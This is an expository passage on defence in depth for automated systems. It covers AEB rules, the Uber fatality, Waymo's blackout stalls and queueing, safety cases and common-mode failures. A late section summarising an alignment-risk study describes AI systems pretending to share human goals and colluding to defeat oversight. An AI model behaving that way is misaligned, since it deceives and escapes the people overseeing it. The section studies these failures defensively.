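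In 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires automatic emergency braking on nearly all new cars and light trucks. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarises its main requirements: a car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h), detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically at up to 90 mph if a collision with a vehicle is imminent. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year.

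The rule also limits spurious activations with two track tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover trenches during roadworks. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. The car fails if AEB adds braking of 0.25 g or more, about a quarter of the deceleration in a hard emergency stop.

Such tests can reveal a crude fault but cannot show that needless braking is rare. A system that brakes needlessly on 1 in 1,000 passes between parked cars would complete 20 test runs without a failure 98% of the time. If a driver made 50 such passes a day, it would brake needlessly once every 20 days on average.

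Carmakers argue that the rule will cause needless braking, and their trade association sued to block it in January 2025. The association's head, John Bozzella, says that cars built to the current standard would behave erratically and frustrate drivers, according to a Reuters report translated in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

A calculation supports part of this argument. At 40 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² has to start braking 0.7 seconds before it would otherwise reach a stationary vehicle. At 80 km/h, it has to start 1.4 seconds before. Steering 2 metres to the side takes about 1 second at either speed. In town, AEB can therefore wait until the driver can no longer steer clear. At 80 km/h, it has to act while the driver may still be about to change lanes, so it will sometimes interrupt a safe manoeuvre. The same problem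 arose with the shuttle and the parked van, but here the primary controller is a human driver.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for most manufacturers to meet its automatic emergency braking requirements from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 deadline stands unless the agency completes the change, as Jacob (2026) notes in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*. NHTSA proposed the delay because cars from model year 2025 did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light in preliminary tests. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

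### Uber's one-second delay

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system, and one human operator was at the wheel. In its 2019 report, the NTSB reconstructed what the system did in the seconds before the crash.

| Time before impact | System's response |
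|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 seconds | Changed the classification several times, including to a bicycle |
| 1.5 seconds | Treated her as an unknown object partly in the lane and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 seconds | Identified an imminent collision and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

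Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions, so it did not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. During that second, the system could check the hazard or find another path, or the operator could take over. The shuttle example involves the same waiting rule, but with a much shorter delay. At 43 mph, the car covered about 19 metres in that second.

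If the car had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the system identified the collision, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 17 mph instead of 39, ignoring the time that brakes take to build up. She would have been much more likely to survive. Under a second rule, if full braking could no longer avoid a collision after the delay, the system only slowed the car gradually and left further action to the operator.

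The Volvo had its own emergency braking, made by a different company, which could have served as a diverse second layer. Uber disabled it whenever the automated system was in control, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system active. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit the pedestrian at under 10 mph in the other three.

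This left the human operator as the last layer. The NTSB found that she had spent about a third of the trip looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The system's alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for even an attentive person to respond. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one five months before the crash and had done little to counter the inattention that sets in when an automated system usually works.

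Uber later removed the delay and changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. In hindsight, the delay was a poor trade, because Uber avoided needless hard stops, which risk a rear-end collision and lose some testing time, but accepted a missed demand when braking mattered most.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs robotaxis with no one at the wheel to take over. When the driving software is uncertain how to proceed, it can request help from a remote human assistant, who answers questions and gives guidance but does not steer. In the terms of the shuttle example, the software monitors its own uncertainty, and the fallback is to stop and wait for human advice.

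On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but the cars sometimes request confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog that delayed the answers.

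Waymo and the city later filed accounts with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services. The times below come from Waymo (2026) and the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which also covers the fire, police and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | First dark signals, which cause Waymo's cars no notable problems for several hours |
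| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above normal |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that blocks a fire crew's route |
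| 17:55 | Waymo suspends the service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars |

The last row shows that suspending a service does not immediately clear its cars from the streets. Cars that had stopped taking passengers still had to park or return to a depot, often through more dark junctions. The second fallback therefore depended partly on the first, which was already overloaded.

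Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the city's own emergency line received about 40% more calls than on an average day. The power cut had increased demand on all these services at once.

### Where the figures come from

At a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo spoke only of a "small number of instances" in which stopped cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It treated the number of stops as confidential but disclosed it voluntarily in its filing three weeks later. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the blackout area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more.

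More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo staff or emergency workers retrieved the rest by hand. San Francisco calculated that there could have been up to 64 such retrievals. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports at least 63 in its account of a city hearing on 2 March 2026.

Later reports of nearly 1,600 stops and about 60 retrievals come from this filing. One of them, GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, summarizes a Fast Company investigation. SFCTA misreported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, almost twice as many as were in the area. Each car made about two long stops on average.

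Not all of the 1,593 stops were failures of the confirmation system. Regulators define such a stop as one in which the car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo points out that its count may include cars caught in ordinary congestion. The count also omits waits of less than two minutes. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one of them for every four successful crossings.

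The city counted far fewer incidents, 42, using reports from the public and its own staff. It had counted 6 on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport, and one bus or tram waited 41 minutes. City staff were too busy to record everything, so the true number was probably higher.

### Why a shared fallback runs out

Waymo had used the same confirmation rule in smaller power cuts without serious trouble. A queue calculation shows how a fallback that works almost perfectly on ordinary days can fail within minutes when many cars need it at once.

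Blasting News (2026) reports that Waymo relies on about 70 remote assistants in the United States and the Philippines. Its fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the time, according to a Reuters analysis in the Cyprus Mail. Suppose that 70 assistants serve 2,500 cars, that each car asks for help once per hour of driving, and that each answer takes a minute. The last two figures are invented.

The fleet then makes about 41 requests a minute, and the assistants can answer 70. Because the cars run into difficulty independently, the number of requests typically varies by only 6 or 7 from one minute to the next. Fewer than 1 request in 10,000 has to wait for a free assistant.

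Now a power cut affects 800 of the cars, and each of these asks for help after every 10 minutes of driving. Without any waiting, the fleet would make 101 requests a minute, so a queue forms. It stops growing only when so many cars are standing still that the rest make no more than 70 requests a minute. If w is the time in minutes from a request to its answer, this happens when

800 / (10 + w) + 1,700 / (60 + w) = 70,

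which gives a w of about 7.8 minutes.

| | Ordinary day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute if no car had to queue | 41 | 101 |
| Time from request to answer | 1 minute | 7.8 minutes |
| Cars standing still in the blackout area, out of 800 | 13 | 350 |
| Cars standing still elsewhere, out of 1,700 | 28 | 200 |

At any moment, nearly half the cars in the blackout area are now stopped. The delay also spreads to cities that have power, because every car uses the same assistants. This is a common-mode failure of the fallback, even though each assistant and car works as designed.

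The calculation also leaves out that some robotaxis were blocking others, as described in an analysis on the website of Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre. An assistant's answer does not help a car stuck behind another stopped car, so someone has to free the cars in the right order.

The operator can hire more assistants or reduce the number of requests. In the example, about 110 assistants would keep the wait to a few seconds, but only 41 of them would be busy on an ordinary day. Halving the requests from the blackout area would reduce the average wait for a free assistant to under 10 seconds, because a moderate change in demand greatly changes the delay when the system is near capacity.

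### What Waymo and the authorities changed

Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, and cars there use this information to cross dark junctions with less help. At the hearing, Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, said cars would not even need to contact an assistant in such cases (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An automatic alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act earlier. Waymo has given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

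Removing the confirmation improves availability, but it also removes a check when junctions are unusually chaotic. Waymo says it adopted the old rule out of caution in its early years. It has not published how often an assistant's answer prevented a mistake, so outsiders cannot judge how much safety is lost without the confirmation. Assistants also make mistakes. Blasting News reports an NTSB finding that one told a robotaxi to pass a school bus whose warning lights were flashing.

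San Francisco has asked the CPUC to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets, take part in joint exercises, and disclose where their cars stop and for how long. The city cannot impose such rules itself, because California regulates robotaxis at the state level. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many cars it runs per remote assistant. Without those figures, the city cannot repeat the queue calculation with real numbers.

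AB 1777, a California law passed in 2024, already addressed part of the problem. It requires robotaxi companies to staff an emergency telephone line and to direct their cars away from an emergency scene within two minutes of a message from responders. These duties began in July 2026. After the power cut, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also said it was writing standards for the responsiveness of remote drivers.

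Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Missy Cummings of George Mason University want additional permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. Koopman argues in the Cyprus Mail that regulators should now demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could also cut mobile networks, which would prevent the cars from reaching an assistant, however many were on duty.

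### Floods, fireworks and traffic cones

Other events in 2026 stopped many robotaxis at once. On 4 July, crowds and road closures after a fireworks display trapped about a dozen Waymo cars in San Francisco. The cars could not stand still indefinitely. According to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, some stood so long that their batteries ran out, and tow trucks had to remove them.

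Floods have caused automated cars both to drive into danger and to stop unnecessarily. In May, a Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. The company paused the service, recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and updated their software, but another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes how cars stopped at flooded junctions in San Francisco on 18 November and blocked traffic. Some of those stops may well have been right, since it is hard to judge the depth of water from a camera image.

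Waymo paused its Bay Area service at about 11 am that day. It had been following the forecast and had already reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Reducing the fleet early means losing some service sooner, but it leaves fewer cars that could get stranded or need to be retrieved. In the queue example, withdrawing half of the 800 cars before the power cut would have kept requests below the assistants' capacity.

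Authorities can also force an operator to cut service. A day before the flood, the California DMV restricted Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company withdrew its robotaxis from freeways in all its markets.

People can deliberately make robotaxis stop. In July 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel protested against the expansion of robotaxi services by putting traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars. A car with a cone on it stopped with its hazard lights flashing until someone removed the cone. As with the provoked false alarms in language models, the protesters could trigger a safety rule without breaking into the software.

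A designer could let the car drive slowly with an object on its bonnet, but the object might be blocking a sensor or be a person's arm. A remote assistant can recognise a cone through the cameras but cannot remove it. The protests showed, on a small scale, a weakness of any robotaxi whose fallback relies on someone going to the car.

The following month, several Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach district, and the company blamed a music festival that had overloaded the mobile network. A network failure like this disconnects many cars from their remote assistants at once.

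In Cruise's worst accident, the car's fallback was to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. The robotaxi's system misclassified the event as a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, but a rule that made cars pull over to prevent obstructions like those in the power cut would create the same danger if a car misjudged what had happened. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and its owner, General Motors, later closed the robotaxi service.

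### Police and firefighters as the last layer

If neither the software nor a remote assistant can move a robotaxi, someone nearby often has to. Blasting News counts at least six emergencies in the months before March 2026 in which police or firefighters had to move a Waymo car. After a roadside fire on a freeway in Redwood City in August 2025, a highway patrol officer drove a Waymo car to a car park about 30 minutes after the call for help.

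Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's emergency management department, said at the March hearing that responders were becoming Waymo's default roadside assistance. Waymo agreed that it relied on responders too much. Waymo has its own roadside teams and contracts with towing firms, but when a robotaxi blocks a fire engine, firefighters are already there and the nearest Waymo team may be far away.

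According to SFMTA, dispatchers had already called the Waymo hotline five times during an earlier emergency on 8 June 2025, spending 38 minutes on the calls without getting an effective response. The company acted only after the mayor sent a text message. He contacted Waymo directly again in December.

Emergency responders who move automated cars act as a safety layer that the company does not pay for or control, and other people need them at the same time. When firefighters move a car, the company's records may show a short interruption of service, while the people waiting for the fire engine lose the most.

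### Counting stops and crashes together

The case for robotaxis rests mainly on crash rates. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, although such crashes are so rare that the reduction could plausibly have been anywhere from 39% to 99%. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo has continued to report large reductions in 2026, using similar comparisons with average drivers.

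The company did this analysis itself, but the study went through peer review, and US rules require companies to report crashes, which makes the counts harder to distort than voluntary figures. I think the evidence for a substantial reduction in injuries is good. That evidence does not include any harm from the ambulance's 40-minute delay, because no collision occurred.

There is no human baseline for stops. Human-driven vehicles also break down, block junctions and cause crashes that close roads, and they contributed heavily to the traffic jams in San Francisco during the power cut. A fleet that crashes less often causes fewer of those closures. A fair comparison would count how many minutes each kind of vehicle obstructs a road per million miles driven, with extra weight for emergency routes.

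The available figures suggest that everyday stops are a modest burden. San Francisco's emergency department records dozens of Waymo incidents a month, including some that are not stops, and Cummings estimates that each delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve, according to GSMinfo. Fifty delays a month would total about 17 hours of obstruction citywide, which is unlikely to outweigh a large reduction in serious injuries.

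However, long stops cluster in power cuts, floods and crowds, when roads are already congested and emergency services are busy, while prevented crashes accumulate with mileage. An average over a year of ordinary driving therefore gives almost no information about the burden of stops during an earthquake.

Crash statistics will also be of little help in judging whether it was wise to drop the confirmation checks. Suppose that crossing dark junctions without them causes one extra crash per 100,000 crossings. At 7,000 crossings per power cut, one extra crash would be expected about every 14 power cuts of the same size, while the improvement in traffic flow would be obvious after the first.

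## How safety cases argue from diversity and how assessors test the argument

An operator often has to decide whether its layers are good enough before there have been enough accidents to estimate an accident rate. It justifies the decision in a safety case. For a layered system, much of the argument depends on the claim that the layers rarely fail together, which is the claim with the least direct evidence.

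### The claims in a safety case

Many safety cases consist of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim states something about the system, evidence is a fact such as a test result, and an argument explains why evidence or narrower claims support a broader claim. In work sponsored by Britain's defence research laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote such templates for autonomous systems with learned components. Their monitor template divides the top claim into three claims about the learned sensor, the guards that check it and the recovery action. A "side claim" has to justify why those three are enough. The researchers consider this structure unremarkable and emphasise the reasoning behind the side claim.

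A safety case for the shuttle can follow the same pattern. Suppose the regulator allows 6 accidents per million trips.

| Claim | What the operator claims | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | At most 6 accidents per million trips on this route, with at most 1% of trip time lost | The claims below, and an argument that they cover every way to have an accident |
| Primary | The AI driver mishandles at most 100 hazards per million trips | Driving records, staged hazards |
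| Monitor | The obstacle checker misses at most 2% of hazards in general | Proof that the code follows its rule, track tests with the real laser |
| Joint failure | The checker misses at most 5% of the hazards that the AI driver mishandles | Replays of the driver's errors, common-mode analysis |
| Fallback works | The controlled stop ends safely at least 99.5% of the time | Brake tests on wet and dry roads, a survey of unsafe stopping places |
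| Fallback is not called too often | At most 1 needless stop in 200 trips, and at most 1 in 100,000 of those ends in a collision | Service logs, a review of every stop |

The checker misses up to 5 of the 100 mishandled hazards, the controlled stop fails on about 0.5 of the other 95, and 5,000 needless stops cause 0.05 collisions. These add up to about 5.5 accidents per million trips. The needless stops also take up 0.5% of trip time, so the last claim supports both halves of the top claim.

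The monitor claim and the joint-failure claim look alike but need different tests. If the two layers erred independently, the checker would miss 2% of the hazards that the AI driver mishandles, the same rate as for other hazards. The operator makes the weaker claim of 5% because hazards that confuse the driver may also be harder than average for the checker.

To show with 95% confidence that the checker misses at most 5% of these hazards, the operator must see it catch 59 in a row. That many hazards would take about 590,000 trips to occur. Replaying laser recordings of errors the AI driver made in trials is quicker, but the result holds only if those errors resemble the ones in service. The checker must also miss far fewer than 5% to have a good chance of passing, because one that missed 5% would pass only about 5% of the time.

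### Looking for reasons to doubt a claim

Assessors test a safety case by looking for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. A rebutting defeater suggests that a claim is false, such as a logged case of the checker missing a cyclist. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without suggesting that the claim is false. For example, the dummies in the track tests may have reflected more laser light than people in ordinary clothes do.

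The TIGARS project, which built the experimental golf cart with a laser monitor, ran into several undercutting defeaters. To test how the cart responded to traffic, Bloomfield and colleagues put a panel printed with a picture of a car in front of it. The panel had a wide white border, and the object detector often classified the panel as a bed. The project's simulator did not always keep time accurately, so two runs of the same test could differ. If a result changed after a software update, the engineers could not be sure the update was the cause.

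The researchers collected defeaters for the 2021 templates in workshops with outside experts. The table lists some of these defeaters, with the mitigations that the templates suggest.

| Reason for doubt | Suggested mitigation | Example in the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| The guard sometimes responds too late | Simplify it, and raise an alert when it struggles to keep up | Heavy rain fills the laser scan with stray points |
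| The guard is so sensitive, or so insensitive, that it makes the wider system unsafe | Analyse the trade-off between the two errors for the whole system | A needless stop on the level crossing |
| The system leaves its permitted conditions without detecting it | Define the conditions precisely, restrict operation | Fog thicker than in any test |
| Nobody can fully verify a learned guard | Use a verifiable type of model, or claim reliability instead of correctness | A learned pedestrian detector as a second checker |
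| The sensor and guard are not diverse enough | Use different input data or separate computers, or justify a level of dependence | Both layers miss dark clothing at dusk |

Some of these mitigations strengthen the system or the evidence, while others weaken the claim. For example, "the second checker detects every pedestrian" is a claim about correctness, so a single miss disproves it. The weaker claim that it "misses at most 3% of pedestrians" can still hold after a few misses, but the rest of the safety case then has to account for them.

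A list of defeaters does not measure how much doubt remains. Bloomfield and colleagues handle confidence qualitatively in their example, so two assessors could accept the same mitigations and still disagree about whether the case is strong enough. Workshops are also limited to the objections that participants can think of.

### Common-mode analysis

Analysts must search separately for defeaters of the joint-failure claim, a process called common-mode analysis. They first list everything the layers share, including things that wiring diagrams don't show.

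| Shared item | How it could defeat both layers of the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Sensors and surroundings | The same puddle splashes mud over the cameras and the laser |
| Data | Neither the driver's training images nor the checker's test recordings include wheelchair users |
| Developers | Engineers who worked on both layers assume that nobody crosses between parked cars |
| Specification | A requirement to ignore objects under 30 cm high leads both teams to ignore a person lying in the road |
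| Computing | Both programs run on one computer, which freezes |
| Power | A voltage dip resets both layers |

They then trace each item through a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the faults that could cause it. In the shuttle's tree, an accident requires an error by the AI driver and a miss by the checker, so the two branches meet at an AND gate. Multiplying 100 driver errors per million trips by a 2% miss rate gives 2 accidents per million trips.

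This multiplication is valid only if no failure appears in both branches. Suppose the shared computer freezes with a hazard ahead on 2 trips in a million. The freeze stops the driver from steering and the checker from braking, so it satisfies the AND gate by itself. It adds 2 accidents per million trips, however good the two programs are.

For each shared cause, the operator has three options:

1. Remove it. If the checker gets its own computer and battery, a freeze of the driver's computer becomes an ordinary demand on the checker.
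2. Test it. Suppose staged trials with dark clothing at dusk show that both layers fail together on 2 trips in a million.
3. Count it. Nobody can rule out that both teams misunderstood the specification in some other way, so the operator adds an allowance of 0.5 per million.

The total is now 2 + 2 + 0.5 = 4.5 accidents per million trips, just within the joint-failure claim's limit of 5. With the shared computer still in place, the total would be 6.5 and the claim would fail. The allowance of 0.5 is the weakest figure because it is a judgement that no test supports. The operator could also stop running the shuttle at dusk, which would remove the largest shared cause of failure but end the dusk service.

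Needless stops require a second fault tree, in which the branches meet at an OR gate because any one cause is enough to stop the shuttle. One of these causes is a failure of the checker's new computer. If it fails on 1 trip in 10,000 and the shuttle stops each time, it adds 100 needless stops per million trips, a small increase on the existing 5,000.

Voting systems need the same analysis. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each detect 90% of objects, a majority vote detects 99.1%. They warn that objects missing from the training data may make all the sensors fail consistently. If all five sensors shared half of their misses, the vote would detect only about 95%.

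The TIGARS note on diversity recommends that developers never assume independence and measure failure correlation by experiment where they can. It suggests sensors from different manufacturers, different training data and machine-learning tools, and a test team separate from the developers. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that such separation does not replace measuring joint failures.

### Repeating the analysis after retraining

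Retraining a model can create shared failures that were absent when the assessors approved the system. Bloomfield and colleagues studied this with a neural network that classified sessions on a computer network as harmless or as attacks. More training raised its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions from 97.7% to 99%, but the retrained model misclassified 784 sessions that it had previously classified correctly.

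Those 784 sessions are less than 0.5% of the test set, but only about 1,700 errors remained after retraining, so nearly half of those were new. The researchers call these new errors regression faults. If an old vision model happened to recognise objects that a laser monitor misses, the new one may not, and both layers would then miss them. The project did not observe this in a vehicle but found nothing to rule it out.

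An average accuracy figure would not show such a change. After each retraining, the shuttle's operator would have to replay the hazards that the checker is known to miss and confirm that the AI driver still handles them. It would also have to replay the retrained driver's errors through the checker.

### Relying on simple guards

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) propose that safety cases should place as little trust as possible in the AI and base the safety claim on simpler, conventional components that guard it. The opposite approach, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, bases the safety claim on how developers trained and tested the AI. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both approaches have merit and that real systems fall between the two.

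The argument from diversity starts from the limits of testing. If a system has run for n hours without failure and an assessor knows nothing else about it, it has about a 50% chance of running another n hours without failure. Supporting a rate of one failure in a billion hours would therefore take about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years.

An assessor who understands the design can do much better. If the assessor is 95% confident from analysis that a system has no faults, n hours of testing without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely. For example, 20 shuttles that each run for 14 hours a day accumulate about 100,000 hours in their first year, so 10,000 hours of testing without failure would support that year of operation. A first year without failure would then support the next.

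This works for a short checking program that engineers can read and analyse, but not for a learned driver, because nobody can examine millions of learned weights and become 95% confident that they contain no dangerous fault. The same difference matters for the possibly-perfect bound, which gives credit for a second channel only if that channel might have no faults at all.

One drawback of the method is that it assumes future conditions will resemble past ones. Another is that the estimated risk is highest for the first passengers. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this early risk acceptable because the estimate is within the safety limit from the start and falls with experience.

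They still see a use for diverse AI layers, but in support of a more modest claim. Nuclear plants often have a control system, a limitation system that corrects drift while the plant keeps running, and a highly assured shutdown system. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system. The limitation system mainly has to make shutdowns rare, so weaker evidence is enough for it.

In a car, a second AI layer could sit between the AI driver and the emergency system. Suppose the AI driver recognises a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The emergency system cannot identify the box and would brake hard. A cautious second AI, which also detects only an unknown obstacle, could change lanes early enough that the emergency system never has to act. If the second AI fails in this role, the car usually makes an unnecessary hard stop.

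The operator needs separate evidence before claiming that the same middle layer also reduces missed hazards. Like further training of the AI driver, the new layer may resolve only hazards that the checker would have caught anyway. In that case, it would make emergency stops rarer without reducing missed hazards.

### Guards that need to perceive the road

A simple guard works best when conventional sensors can measure whatever makes the system unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain volume of air. Ordinary navigation and guidance systems can determine the drone's position and turn it back. They also suggest changing the task to make such a guard possible. For example, a shuttle bus on its own isolated track would not need AI to recognise other traffic.

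On a public road, the guard needs the positions of people and vehicles. An easy solution is to check the AI driver's planned actions against the output of the driver's own vision model. If that model misses a pedestrian, the guard will miss the pedestrian too, even if its checking program is flawless. A guard with its own learned vision model avoids this dependence, but then assessors cannot verify the guard either.

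The table summarizes some of the architectures that Bloomfield and Rushby compare. "Assured" means there is strong justified confidence in the system's critical properties.

| Architecture | Assessment | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | Not assured | Testing cannot provide enough evidence |
| AI with a guard that uses the AI's picture of the road | Not assured | Missed objects are missing for both |
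| Two different vision systems that build one picture, with an action guard | Weakly assured | Both systems may miss the same object |
| AI with a conventional backup guard | Assured | Interventions may be crude and frequent |
| Two vision systems, an action guard and a conventional backup | Assured | The AI layers must make backup interventions rare enough |

"Assured" in the fourth row depends on the backup covering the relevant hazards. Automatic emergency braking shows how narrow that coverage can be. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems helped somewhat against rear-end crashes but not at all against side-on collisions at junctions. They also cite a study that sorted 5.9 million crashes of human-driven vehicles into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions.

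For obstacles directly ahead, a last-second guard may not need to interpret all those situations, because it has only a few possible responses, mainly braking and swerving. At a junction, though, braking can leave the car in the path of crossing traffic, so the guard needs enough information about its surroundings to choose the right response.

A crude guard can also restrict the primary without intervening, because the AI driver has to avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger emergency braking. The secondary controller of the Boeing 777 has a similar effect. A log of interventions would not include that loss. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want engineers to design the layers together, so that unintended differences between them do not cause unnecessary stops. This partly conflicts with keeping the development teams separate for diversity.

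One proposal is to make a conventional backup less crude by replacing it with several specialised ones. A radar with emergency braking might suit slow traffic, while on a highway a camera without AI could look further ahead and reduce speed. A detector would identify the current situation and select the matching backup. All the backups would share this detector, and an error in it would put the wrong one in charge. In a TIGARS experiment with a model car, one network decided whether the track ahead was straight or curved and passed control to a specialist network. This clearly outperformed a single network, but the first network sometimes chose the wrong specialist.

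Bloomfield and Rushby have not solved the problem with perception, which they list as a topic for further research. Their approach gives the strongest safety case where a guard can measure danger directly, but if the guard needs AI to perceive danger, the case again depends on how often two learned models fail together, which assessors have to measure.

### Shared failure conditions among alignment techniques

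Developers of advanced AI also invoke defence in depth when they combine several alignment techniques, methods meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined to what extent such techniques would fail under the same conditions.

They chose seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them:

- Cost: the technique reduces performance so much that developers do not use it.
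- Capability: the system becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: early in its training, the system starts to pretend that it shares human goals.
- Collusion: AI systems cooperate to defeat the oversight of one another.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes harmful behaviour on other tasks.
- Evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
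- Generalisation: good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

For each pair, they judged from the literature and their own reasoning whether the condition could defeat the technique. The last column shows the markings from their summary table.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Training favours answers that people rate highly | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation |
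| AI feedback | A model rates the answers using written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same six as for AI feedback |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers change internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
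| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker models, and the results train a stronger one | Cost, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |

The three techniques that fit most easily into current training have nearly the same weaknesses. If the markings are right, adding AI feedback to human feedback provides little protection under the conditions where human feedback fails. Debate and representation engineering clearly share only one failure condition, generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. They know of no highly capable general system that uses debate, and they leave open whether the two techniques would work together.

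Unlike the other conditions, loss of usefulness can keep an effective technique from protecting anyone. If a technique makes a system much less useful, developers leave it out, much as operators bypass a monitor that stops them too often.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and its markings are judgements rather than measurements. The markings also do not show how likely each condition is. Two techniques might share five conditions that each have a probability of 0.1%, while another two share a single condition with a probability of 20%. The second pair would share fewer conditions but could fail together far more often.

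Some of the paper's markings are also uncertain. The table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. Dung and Mai also left out monitors and other controls on a running system. These controls might fail under different conditions from the training methods, and they are the layers whose joint failures a developer could most easily measure. The analysis is therefore more useful as a list of shared causes to investigate than as support for a joint-failure claim.

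### What regulators and standards accept

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) guides NRC staff who review digital control and protection systems. According to this guidance, conventional design analysis cannot predict how likely a hidden design fault is to disable several copies of a system at once. Analysts instead assume that such a failure happens and examine whether the rest of the plant can cope with it, using realistic rather than worst-case assumptions.

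For a loss of protection, the guidance has the applicant assume that the failure coincides with normal operation, a disturbance or an accident that needs the protection. For a spurious activation, the applicant treats the activation as the initiating event. The same approach would suit the shuttle's misunderstood specification. The operator could assume that both layers ignore a person lying in the road, then assess whether the low speed limit and the remote attendant would prevent serious harm. This would replace the argument for an allowance of 0.5 accidents per million trips.

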